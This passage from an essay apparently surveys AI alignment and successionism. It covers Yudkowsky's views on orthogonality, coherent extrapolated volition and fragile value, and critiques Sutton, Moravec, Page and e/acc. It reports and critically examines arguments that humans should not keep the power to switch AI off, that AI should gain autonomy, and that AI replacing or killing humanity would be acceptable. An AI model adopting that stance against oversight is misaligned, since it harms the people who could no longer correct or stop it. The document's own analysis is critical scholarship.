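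By 1997 he had an argument to fill the gap, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every action is as good as every other. This possibility, even if it is likely, gives no reason to choose one action over another, so people may as well act as if life has a meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find out what the meaning is, so he concluded that humanity needed a superintelligence to find it. He thought anyone who objected that the machine would wipe everyone out must believe either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, and that neither belief gave a reason not to build it.

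The arithmetic is sound, but Yudkowsky later traced the mistake to an assumption he had not noticed making, that any mind that worked out what was right would necessarily do it. Without that assumption, the machine could work out that wiping out humanity was wrong and do it anyway.

Yudkowsky's first doubts about technology came from arguing with other technophiles. Around 1997 or 1998, as he recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), some of them claimed that unassailable walls of diamond-like material would make it easy to defend against molecular nanotechnology. He replied that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon. During the debate, he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake, and not only individual lives. But he concluded only that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to keep his existing plan. *The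 Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources needed and proposed an institution to pursue the plan. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000. Bostrom gave much the same reason for hastening superintelligence in 2002.

Most of this story rests on Yudkowsky's memory, which he warns readers may be unreliable. He finds his old writing too painful to reread, and people who were there have corrected him once. The 1996 message at least confirms that he wanted to hasten superintelligence.

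### Why a smarter mind need not be a better one

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that a benevolent AI would need. At the time, he still regarded them as a precaution. He was not sure that a superintelligence could have worthless goals.

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was writing about a device that forced certain outcomes to happen without any thought. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and he saw the device as a third example of what he called an optimisation process, which steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. An AI of this kind uses a model to predict the outcomes of its actions, scores those outcomes with a rule called a utility function, and takes the actions that lead to high scores. With a different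 utility function, the same system would steer towards different outcomes. Nothing in this description makes a system more likely to drop a silly goal as it gets smarter. Bostrom later named this independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis.

Yudkowsky then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997 and saw that it would have killed everyone for no purpose. As far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". This is close to a literal version of Heidegger's standing-reserve, except that nobody would be left to use it.

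The argument shows that a superintelligence with worthless goals is possible. How likely one is depends on how people build it.

Yudkowsky had once hoped to build a mind with no goals of its own and let it discover morality. In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), he explains why this cannot work. A mind has to run some particular computation to think, and designers who know nothing about morality have no reason to expect one program to find it rather than another. The mind itself would have no reason to trust its own reasoning over a Ouija board. The designers also could not recognise the right answer if the machine printed it out.

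Yudkowsky concluded that people have to start from the moral intuitions they already have, such as the belief that joy is better than sorrow. They can revise any of these later, but only by using other intuitions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, connects Yudkowsky's distrust of unguided minds with his equally bleak view of nature.

### Humanism without an age limit

Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist through all of this, and by 2007 he was presenting transhumanism as ordinary humanism. In "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism", he held that it is only common sense applied to cases outside modern experience (Yudkowsky, 2007). One example, included in Fri Tanke's Swedish reprint, *Transhumanism som förenklad humanism*, is a 120-year-old who is starting to feel slightly sickly. Yudkowsky argued that if medicine could restore this person to full health, it would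 be good to do so. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe that life stops being good at some age, and should explain which age and why. He saw no reason to stop at a million years.

This argument is persuasive about the 120-year-old but less so about living a million years, because someone can think life is good at every age and still doubt that one person's memories and attachments would hold together for that long. A rule without exceptions isn't true just because it is easier to state.

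The essay is mostly consistent with Yudkowsky's later insistence that human values are complicated, despite seeming to conflict with it. He objects to age limits on what is good, and his list of good things already includes beauty, laughter, challenge and learning.

### Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

If people must start from their own values, the designers of a superintelligence still have to decide whose values to use and how to handle mistaken ones. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

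"Volition" here means what someone would choose if they understood the situation. In the example from LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B would follow his volition rather than his decision. Extrapolating his volition means imagining what he would choose if he knew what you know.

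The AI would do the same for everyone now alive. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says, roughly, that the AI would predict what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would then compare the results and act only to the extent that most of these extrapolated people would want the same things. For instance, if nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, the AI would prevent that. In his original definition, Yudkowsky also imagined that people "had grown up farther together", so the AI would have to predict how they would influence one another.

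The procedure is meant to keep out the programmers' own tastes. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish once nobody needed it. He adds that he is barred from programming this in because it is only his opinion, and that if he is right, humanity's extrapolated wishes will produce it anyway.

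But people's wishes may conflict. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a simulated world will eventually die out. More knowledge might bring their wishes closer together, or it might show them more clearly how little they have in common. In the second case the AI would not act on the question. That is safe, but if most questions divide people this way, the AI may do almost nothing.

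Yudkowsky recommends the procedure only to people who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and he does not propose it for a first attempt. The procedure does not help anyone reach that level of confidence.

### Nine digits out of ten

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals come in reliable detail from human morals, including the standards people use to revise their morals. On this view, an AI with most human values would not produce most of a good future. *Complexity of value* compares the problem to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

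Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that lack one human value. A mind without boredom finds the best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, and there is nobody to enjoy them. He admits he doesn't know whether this third kind of mind is possible.

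Yudkowsky disputes the idea that boredom is so useful that any successful mind would have it. He draws on a standard problem in AI, the choice between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. Exploring is worthwhile as long as the likely improvement, multiplied by the number of times it can be used, outweighs the effort of searching. Once the known option is good enough, an efficient agent stops searching and repeats it. People keep wanting something new because repeated experiences lose value for them, a quirk of how they evolved.

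The examples don't all support the thesis equally well. If the value of a future were the sum of separate parts, losing one part would remove only that part's value. Yudkowsky's thesis requires at least some of the parts to multiply, so that a zero in any of them makes the product zero. This is plausible for consciousness, because a joke can't amuse anyone if nobody is conscious to hear it. It is less clear for boredom, because someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good could call the mind replaying its perfect moment the best possible future. Yudkowsky says that only some losses would be total, and in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three values that matter most.

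The argument also assumes that one goal system controls the future and pushes it very hard in one direction. Several minds sharing control, with slightly different gaps in their values, might correct one another.

### Strange minds are welcome

Successionists often suspect people who worry about alignment of speciesism, which means favouring one's own species simply because one belongs to it. *Value is Fragile* opens with an imaginary critic who makes this objection. The critic pictures a galactic civilisation of agents who are nothing like humans but find great value in their own goals, and refuses to bind it to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things". Yudkowsky replies that he would be delighted with such a civilisation, even if he could never understand its pleasures or its people's life stories, and that he thinks this is what the future looks like if things go right.

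So human bodies have no special place in his argument. He thinks the preference for a rich variety of minds is itself a human value, and that a machine built to maximise paperclips would not share it. If nobody puts that preference into the AI, nothing will produce the wonderful alien future. In *In Praise of Boredom* he adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness.

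In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky describes the dispute as one about empirical predictions. Both sides would welcome beings whose lives are worth living, but they disagree about whether a badly aligned AI would create any. This is true of many successionists, but it probably oversimplifies the disagreement, because someone who values complexity or intelligence for its own sake might know exactly what the paperclip factory would be like and still approve of it.

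In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells a parable about an engineer who is relieved that the AI's goals will probably be complex, because he values complexity. The AI then burns every human for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures dance and no two ever speak the same line. The shows are complex in the technical sense, but they have no audience, because the AI has no feelings and has long since taken itself apart to make room for more puppets.

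Soares distinguishes selfish desires from inclusive ones. He likes vanilla ice cream, but has no wish to make an AI like it. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to get whatever they enjoy instead. He wants the AI to share the inclusive kind of desire, but sees no reason to expect that it will on its own. In another of his parables, an ant queen's drones reply "that's a you thing" when humans ask them whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life.

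The parables illustrate the position but are weak evidence for it, and Soares says he is stating his view, not arguing for it. In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the view was too bleak. He argued that humans care slightly about what weaker, even powerless, creatures want, and that an AI that cared even a trillionth as much about people as about everything else could spare the resources to leave them alive. Christiano still gave an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people and strongly wanted to avoid one. Soares replied that slight, clumsy kindness might not help much, since humans who tried to grant the wishes of very alien minds could easily ruin them. Another commenter loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens.

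Christiano also thought that Soares had misunderstood the people he was arguing with. According to Christiano, they think a universe full of paperclips seems horrifying only on the unrealistic assumption that whatever an AI makes will be sterile.

The claim that the future would be sterile is the weakest point in the cosmopolitan reply. Yudkowsky's 2017 version concerns agents with random utility functions, but present systems are unlikely to have random goals because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. His thesis allows for this, because it requires "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals, and training on human text is a kind of inheritance. It is still unclear whether that inheritance is detailed and reliable enough, and thought experiments about paperclips can't settle the question.

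### A halt on the way to a posthuman future

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because developers grow these systems through training and cannot choose what goals they end up with. They call for an international halt to development. They also support research into making people more intelligent, hoping that smarter humans could one day solve alignment. Yudkowsky had advertised a guide to enhancing human intelligence in the same 1996 message that urged everyone towards the Singularity. He still supports enhancement but now wants to stop the development of superintelligence.

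Yudkowsky's wish to halt AI development is odd given his view of regulation. As a boy he thought that regulators killed people by delaying progress, and in 2008 he still largely agreed. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. He treats AI differently because extinction, unlike ordinary disasters, would leave no survivors to learn from it. Regulators and companies could learn even from a mistake as terrible as thalidomide, a drug that caused about 10,000 children worldwide to be born with malformations. This is a good reason to make an exception for AI if the risk of extinction is as high as he believes.

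In Bostrom's 2026 model, launching superintelligence increases people's average remaining years only if the chance of extinction is below 97%. Taken literally, the title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies a higher chance. At 99%, people would live an average of 14 more years with the launch and 40 without it, so under Bostrom's formula they should not build it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could therefore agree about the value of a thousand-year life and still reach opposite conclusions about building superintelligence if they estimated the risk differently.

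### Does "human values" bring back a human essence?

The first part of the nostalgia charge, that the critic simply dislikes new things, doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who grew up making that accusation against others. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to the environmental pessimists of the 1970s, and came to see history as a long fight between scientists and people who had opposed vaccines and steam engines. He included theologians "calling for a return to a perfect age that never existed" among those opponents. He had every motive to go on believing that superintelligence would be good, since he had staked his life on it, and it took him about six years to stop. Dislike of technology doesn't explain this change of mind, although someone can abandon one exaggerated belief for its opposite. Robin Hanson, who reviewed the 2025 book, suspects a fear of the future instead.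 Émile Torres uses Yudkowsky's remarks to argue that transhumanists threaten humanity too.

Yudkowsky doesn't measure the present against a lost past either. He wants the future to be better than anything so far. But he thinks the standard for "better" exists only in human brains, which leaves him open to the charge of humanism. He wants to preserve "human values" while bodies and machines change completely, and those values could be a version of the human essence that Simondon objected to.

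Yudkowsky would deny that human values are an essence in the usual sense, because he thinks that evolution produced them by accident and that other minds need not have them. One reader of *Could Anything Be Right?* objected that this makes them arbitrary, since a moral instinct found in human DNA has no more authority than a commandment found on a stone tablet. Yudkowsky can accept that morality has no authority outside human minds. He argues that people have only their own moral instincts to judge the commandment with.

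Extrapolation makes the proposal depend even less on a fixed human essence, because the AI aims at what people would want after learning and changing, which may be very different from what they want now. The procedure does need people to have enough in common for their wishes to agree, but whether they do is a factual question, and if they don't, the AI does little. Yudkowsky proposes a way to find out how much of human nature is shared, rather than assuming a shared nature as a traditional humanist does.

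The designers still have to make two choices. They have to decide what counts as an improvement in a person's thinking before the AI can extrapolate anything, and that decision already expresses values. They also have to choose a starting date. If tools have always helped shape what people care about, as Simondon's view suggests, a procedure that starts from everyone alive in 2026 might produce different results from one that starts from hunter-gatherers. Yudkowsky could reply that wiser people would overcome such differences, but nobody has a way to test this.

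The other part of the humanism charge is that Yudkowsky counts only human interests. This is wrong about who may benefit, but more accurate about who decides. The procedure extrapolates only from existing humans, so the wishes of a chimpanzee or a conscious AI would matter only if the extrapolated humans cared about them. Yudkowsky has shown that people must begin with their own moral sense, but it doesn't follow that they should exclude everyone else from the decision.

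## Richard Sutton and others who welcome AI as humanity's heir

Yudkowsky would happily leave the future to strange minds if their lives were worth living, but he thinks present methods would produce something much worse. Richard Sutton also expects machines to inherit the future, and he thinks people should be proud of them and not insist on staying in control. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Others held this view before him, and some of its best-known phrases come from a roboticist writing in the 1980s.

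### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University argued that humans inherit from their ancestors through both genes and culture, meaning the information people keep in their heads, libraries and, increasingly, computers. Culture had always needed living people to maintain it, but Moravec expected machines to take over this work gradually. Once machines could repair, copy and improve themselves, culture would pass from one generation of them to the next, and our DNA would be "out of a job". Another passage in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children* describes a world in which the human race has been swept away, "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

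In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of his later book *Robot*, Hans Moravec admits that intelligent machines could quickly "displace us from existence". He is less alarmed than many people because he regards the machines as our children, "ourselves in more potent form", and he advises humanity to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In a 1995 *Wired* article excerpted in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he said robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

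Moravec thinks that human instincts suit the tribal villages where our ancestors lived, and that adapting to anything else has become such a strain that schooling can take up half a working lifetime. Under his plan, once machines do the work, the remaining humans could return to something like village life. Unlike Mumford's neolithic villagers, who directed their own work, they would have no essential work to direct. They would depend on "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, and the future would belong to "wild" ones that nobody constrained.

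Part of the attraction is a hatred of death that Moravec shares with the transhumanists. He complains that too much of what a mind has worked for dies with the body. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes two writers with similar views, Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who describe the human dilemma as "First we suffer, then we die." Some people still hope to escape it. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, repeats an AI researcher's story about a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having biological children, because people could now upload their minds. But a hatred of death is a reason to move human minds into machines, not to leave the world to machines that were never anybody's mind.

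### Larry Page calls Elon Musk a speciesist

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose recollection Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats. Page thought that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. When Musk disagreed, Page accused him of speciesism, as the journalist Sigal Samuel recounts in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Page has also reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "sentimental nonsense", according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*.

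The accusation is persuasive because it extends the argument against cruelty to animals. A pig's suffering should count even though the pig isn't human, and a conscious machine's suffering should count for the same reason. But taking a being's interests seriously doesn't oblige anyone to create it or be replaced by it. People who object to factory farming don't conclude that pigs should replace humanity. Page would have to show that digital minds would be worth more than the people they replaced, and that this would entitle them to take over. (The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued much more carefully for replacing humanity with artificial beings.) Letting minds compete is also a poor way to find the most valuable ones, because competition selects for the ability to win rather than for value.

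### Sutton's argument, premise by premise

Sutton asked similar questions the same year. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes a 2015 talk in which he told his listeners to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In a 2023 talk on succession, he said that AI "could displace us from existence", Moravec's phrase, and that "we should not resist succession".

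Sutton gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His argument has four premises. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable.

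This conclusion allows for machines or for augmented humans, which Bostrom and other transhumanists hoped for. In a future of augmented humans, people's descendants are still in charge. So even if all four premises are true, they don't show that machines will replace people. They also don't show that humans will die out, since people can lose power and still survive.

Nobody governs the whole world, as Sutton says, but that does not mean AI cannot be halted. Countries that disagree about nearly everything else have sometimes agreed on one narrow matter, such as phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The international halt that Yudkowsky wants would be far harder because the rewards for cheating would be enormous, but it would not require countries to agree on how to run the world. Sutton also campaigns to keep his premise true. In a Singapore lecture reported in NUS's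 *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said that many calls for AI safety "are really calls for centralised control" and urged his audience to resist them. If people have to resist these calls, then the lack of central control is partly their choice.

Sutton also told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or states, which suggests that they have little control to lose. This overlooks the control people have over their own lives. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and notes that people can have it at one level but not at another. Someone with no say in national politics can usually still feed a family and choose how to spend the weekend. A superintelligence with different goals for the planet could take that control away too.

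The claim that researchers will understand intelligence supports Sutton's optimism more than it supports his prediction, because companies could build powerful AI without understanding it. Sutton says that people can make children without knowing how their minds work, whereas AI is designed intelligence that we do understand. His own research doesn't fit this contrast well. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he told an audience at MIT he wanted to design a mind that contains nothing specific to the world and learns from experience. In his proposed design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), an agent sets itself small problems, as a baby does with a piece of string, and builds its own concepts by solving them. Sutton thinks the core of such a mind might fit into about five pages of code. Its designers could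 understand every line and still have little idea what the agent believed after ten years or what problems it had set itself, much as parents can understand how an embryo develops without knowing what their child will come to believe.

His recent work is mostly about how to build this mind. The Tech's account of the lecture doesn't mention succession. Sutton admitted in the lecture that he could not yet show OaK working at a large scale, mainly because networks that keep learning tend to forget old things or lose the ability to learn new ones. He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They want to build a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

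Sutton's most plausible claim is that AI progress will continue past the human level. The human brain is not an obvious upper limit on intelligence, and a deliberate halt is what would most likely stop researchers at that level.

Sutton's claim that greater intelligence brings power is less secure. It looks convincing when we compare species, since people decide what happens to chimpanzees, but the link is weaker among people. The most intelligent people seldom run countries, and Ellul remarked that few technicians even want political power. A superintelligence might be so far ahead of us that these exceptions would not matter. Yudkowsky would agree with Sutton about that, but he would take it as a reason to find out the machine's goals before switching it on.

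### From "will happen" to "should be welcomed"

Sutton told Patel that he was just trying to be realistic about where things were going and ask how people should feel about it. Moments later he encouraged them to think positively. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he also goes from description to recommendation, this time within one sentence, writing that we can see AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced".

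This does not follow. Ageing has been inevitable for everyone who has ever lived, and transhumanists have spent decades refusing to embrace it. If nobody can prevent something, it may be sensible to stop fighting it, but being proud of it requires a separate reason. Sutton also accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, so people can still try to influence the outcome.

He does offer separate reasons, one of which is that AI is a triumph of self-knowledge because it is teaching us what intelligence is. He calls intelligence an "essential part of humanness", which is closer to the fixed human essence that Simondon complained about than anything in Yudkowsky's writing. If intelligence is the part of people that matters, a machine with more of it carries on what mattered. Someone who thinks affection or a sense of humour matters just as much will see less continuity.

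Sutton also welcomes AI because of its place in the history of the universe, which he divides into four great stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed things that can themselves design. Living things make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and improve their own design. He thinks we should be proud to bring about this transition. But an enormous transition isn't necessarily good. If machines turned a galaxy into paperclips, that would also be a new stage in its history. Sutton says he is taking the point of view of the universe. Samuel replies that value does not come from any cosmic vantage point, because things are always valuable to someone.

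Sutton also suggests that how people react to AI depends largely on how they feel about change. He expects people who think the world is fine to be suspicious of change, whereas he thinks the world is "pretty bad" and is open to it. This is a mild version of the charge that critics are nostalgic, and it targets their motives. Patel replied that a Russian fed up with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Sutton's explanation also doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who thinks the present is far worse than the future could be and opposes superintelligence for that reason.

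Finally, Sutton warns against entitlement, the feeling that things should always go our way because we were here first. He finds it "kind of aggressive" to demand that the future develop as one wishes. He is partly right, but the criticism applies at least as well to the people building superintelligence, because a laboratory that creates humanity's successor imposes its own idea of the future on everyone else.

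### Is an AI like a child?

Much of the appeal of successionism comes from comparing AI to children. Parents expect to die before their children and often hope that their children will surpass them. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asked a Wall Street Journal writer whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes an earlier event, in Toronto in 2023, where Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable and even necessary to give advanced AI autonomy.

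The comparison is sound in that makers can have duties to what they make. If people build minds that can suffer and have wishes of their own, it would be hard to justify permanently keeping the power to switch them off.

The comparison with children works much less well as a reason to accept being replaced. Children grow up alongside other people's children, and the old die of old age, not because the young have pushed them out. If one family's children left no room for anyone else's, other families would not see them as the next generation. A couple who have a baby are also deciding mainly for their own household, whereas on Sutton's account, whoever builds the first superintelligence may be choosing an heir for eight billion people, many of whom already have children they want to leave the world to.

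Parents also have more reason to be relaxed than AI developers. A baby's brain is much like its parents' brains, and it normally comes with a capacity for affection and guilt. Even so, nobody relies on upbringing alone. Parents can't switch a child off, but if a grown son starts killing people, the police will stop him. They can do so because no single person is stronger than everyone else together, but by Sutton's own reasoning about power, a superintelligence might be.

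Patel used the comparison to argue for something close to alignment. He said it would be wrong to plan for a son to become president, but good parents do try to raise children who would behave decently if they ever gained power. AI developers could similarly aim for systems that are honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

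Sutton then added a condition, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He called this a very important point, but it concedes more than he seems to notice. If succession needs people's agreement, they may well refuse, so it isn't inevitable. Sutton could reply that people will voluntarily hand over one task after another. This may be how it happens, but a long series of voluntary steps can still lead to an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen.

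Sutton also told Patel that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified because they are not us. But if seeing AIs as kin is a choice, kinship can't be the reason to welcome them, because people would have to feel welcoming already to make that choice. Patel pointed out that kinship would not settle the matter anyway, since the Nazis were human and no one would be happy to leave the future to them.

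Sutton does propose a way to bring up an AI. He told his Singapore audience that we should change the world the AI lives in, rather than the AI itself, so that it sees cooperation as natural. People who grow up where it is irrational to cooperate, he said, will not cooperate. This advice is sensible as long as humans and machines need each other. But if AI becomes as powerful as Sutton expects, humans may eventually have nothing to offer that it could not get more easily without them, and cooperation would stop being rational for the stronger side. Moravec had already thought ahead to this point, which is when he tells people to bow out.

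In the Wall Street Journal essay, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, says he has often heard AI researchers complain at dinners and parties that people who have children become too committed to the human species. Successionists who agree are in an awkward position, because they ask people to feel like parents towards machines while distrusting what actual parents feel.

### Ellul's history with the opposite verdict

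Like Ellul, Sutton describes a development that nobody is steering and nobody can stop. Ellul blamed the logic of technique, while Sutton's reason is that no one has the authority to call a halt, so some researcher somewhere will carry on. Sutton thinks people should be proud of where this process is going, whereas Ellul thought they were losing their freedom to it.

Sutton and Ellul disagree partly because they fear different threats to freedom. Sutton worries about authorities that take too much power and abuse it, and he wants decentralised cooperation instead. Decentralisation would not have reassured Ellul, because a hundred competing laboratories with no one above them still have to adopt whatever works best or fall behind. The succession Sutton welcomes would come about through much the same kind of competition, without a tyrant to impose it.

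If the same belief about history leads one man to despair and the other to pride, the belief cannot justify either reaction. Their real disagreement is about whether it matters more that people direct their own lives or that intelligence keeps growing, which no prediction can settle.

Feenberg complained that Ellul neglected the human decisions behind technical progress. The complaint fits Sutton better, because Sutton makes some of those decisions himself. Besides Oak Lab, he co-founded the Openmind Research Institute in 2023, which gives its AI research away so that no country can control it. Someone can believe an event is inevitable and still try to make it go well, but a leading researcher who builds the technology, publishes it and campaigns against anyone who might limit it is helping to make his own forecast come true.

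Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make a similar argument without Sutton's talk of pride. In an essay quoted by Kulveit (2025) in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, they say that the only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. This leaves out slowing it down together, which they would have to rule out for their argument to hold.

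### A worthy heir or any heir

People used to argue about successionism in talks and at parties, but it now has an organised following as well. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Samuel attended for Vox, on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said AI could remain just a tool for people, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

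Faggella's argument rests on consciousness, which he compares to a flame that humanity carries like a torch. He thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that we should let machines carry it if they could take it much further than we can and have experiences better than any we can imagine. The guests disagreed about what should happen to humans. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them.

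Faggella and the company researcher want different things. Faggella wants a worthy heir, so he has to be able to say which heirs would be unworthy. By his own argument, a brilliant machine with no inner life would be unworthy, because it would have put the flame out. The researcher would apparently accept any machine that had read enough human text, whether or not it could feel anything.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to say what a worthy heir would need. One requirement is consciousness, which in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like brain waves. The heirs should also be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a model already run at once, but it isn't clear whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. Alexander also wants humanity's heirs to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity.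 Any successful machine would study physics, because physics helps with goals such as making paperclips, but it might have no use for music.

No one yet knows how to test a machine for consciousness, so people who take these conditions seriously have good reason to go slowly and would want much the same policies as people who fear AI. Kulveit suspects that many successionists avoid this conclusion by defending the claim that some form of succession might one day be good, while acting on the claim that the succession we would get by racing ahead now would be good. The first claim is easy to defend, but it does not make the second likely to be true.

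Sutton is hard to place because it is unclear whether he would accept any AI as a successor. He told the Wall Street Journal that he sees nothing sacred in human DNA, and that if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought it would be OK for AI to wipe us out. A worthless successor would fail that condition. But he also says in his abstract that we should embrace AI simply because it is inevitable, which would justify accepting even a worthless successor.

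Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, comes closest to accepting any heir on principle. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Based Beff Jezos", started the movement in 2022 and says that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon starts from a theory about the physics of life, according to which matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. He infers that the universe favours futures in which this happens more, and that e/acc should help it along. Even if the physics is right, it is a strange basis for a goal. People put out forest fires, even though fires are very effective at turning usable energy into disorder. A movement to promote one outcome would also be unnecessary if the universe favoured that outcome so strongly.

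Not all of e/acc's famous admirers are successionists. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* insists that people will always be the masters of technology, whereas successionists expect that they won't.

Musk's position has become less clear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Musk, whom Page called a speciesist, was now describing as a success something he used to dread. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans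 with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also took the post to be about a successor species. They may be right, but Musk wrote only one sentence and didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

Even a worthy heir might not justify giving up what already exists. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* describes an engineered forest where the trees grow handholds, the bears never attack anyone and there are no mosquitoes. The author would love to visit it but would not want it to replace all forests. Someone who feels this way about humanity is open to a mild form of the nostalgia charge, because they value humanity partly for already being here. That seems forgivable, since most parents would not swap their children for better-behaved ones.

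There appears to be no survey of how many AI researchers or members of the public would accept a worthy heir, or any heir at all, so estimates rest on impressions. Lanier thinks that few people want AI to supplant us but that those who do hold very influential positions. Torres says, plausibly but without citing a poll, that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligence to take over. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large fraction of the AI safety community would prefer a sufficiently advanced and well-aligned AI to a slower future with human descendants, but it too presents this as an impression. If this is even partly true, some of the people working to prevent AI disasters want a worthy heir.

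### Does successionism spread because it is comforting?

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher who also writes about how people could gradually lose influence to AI, argues that successionism spreads because it relieves the discomfort of building advanced AI. Most people who build it know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they continue and want to think of themselves as good. They are also uncomfortable with the thought that machines will soon make human achievements irrelevant. Successionism lets them believe that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Kulveit argues that people constantly recombine old ideas, such as Moravec's mind children or the campaign against speciesism, and that the combinations that ease this discomfort catch on whether or not they are true. He thinks the pressure to ease it is strongest for people closest to the technology.

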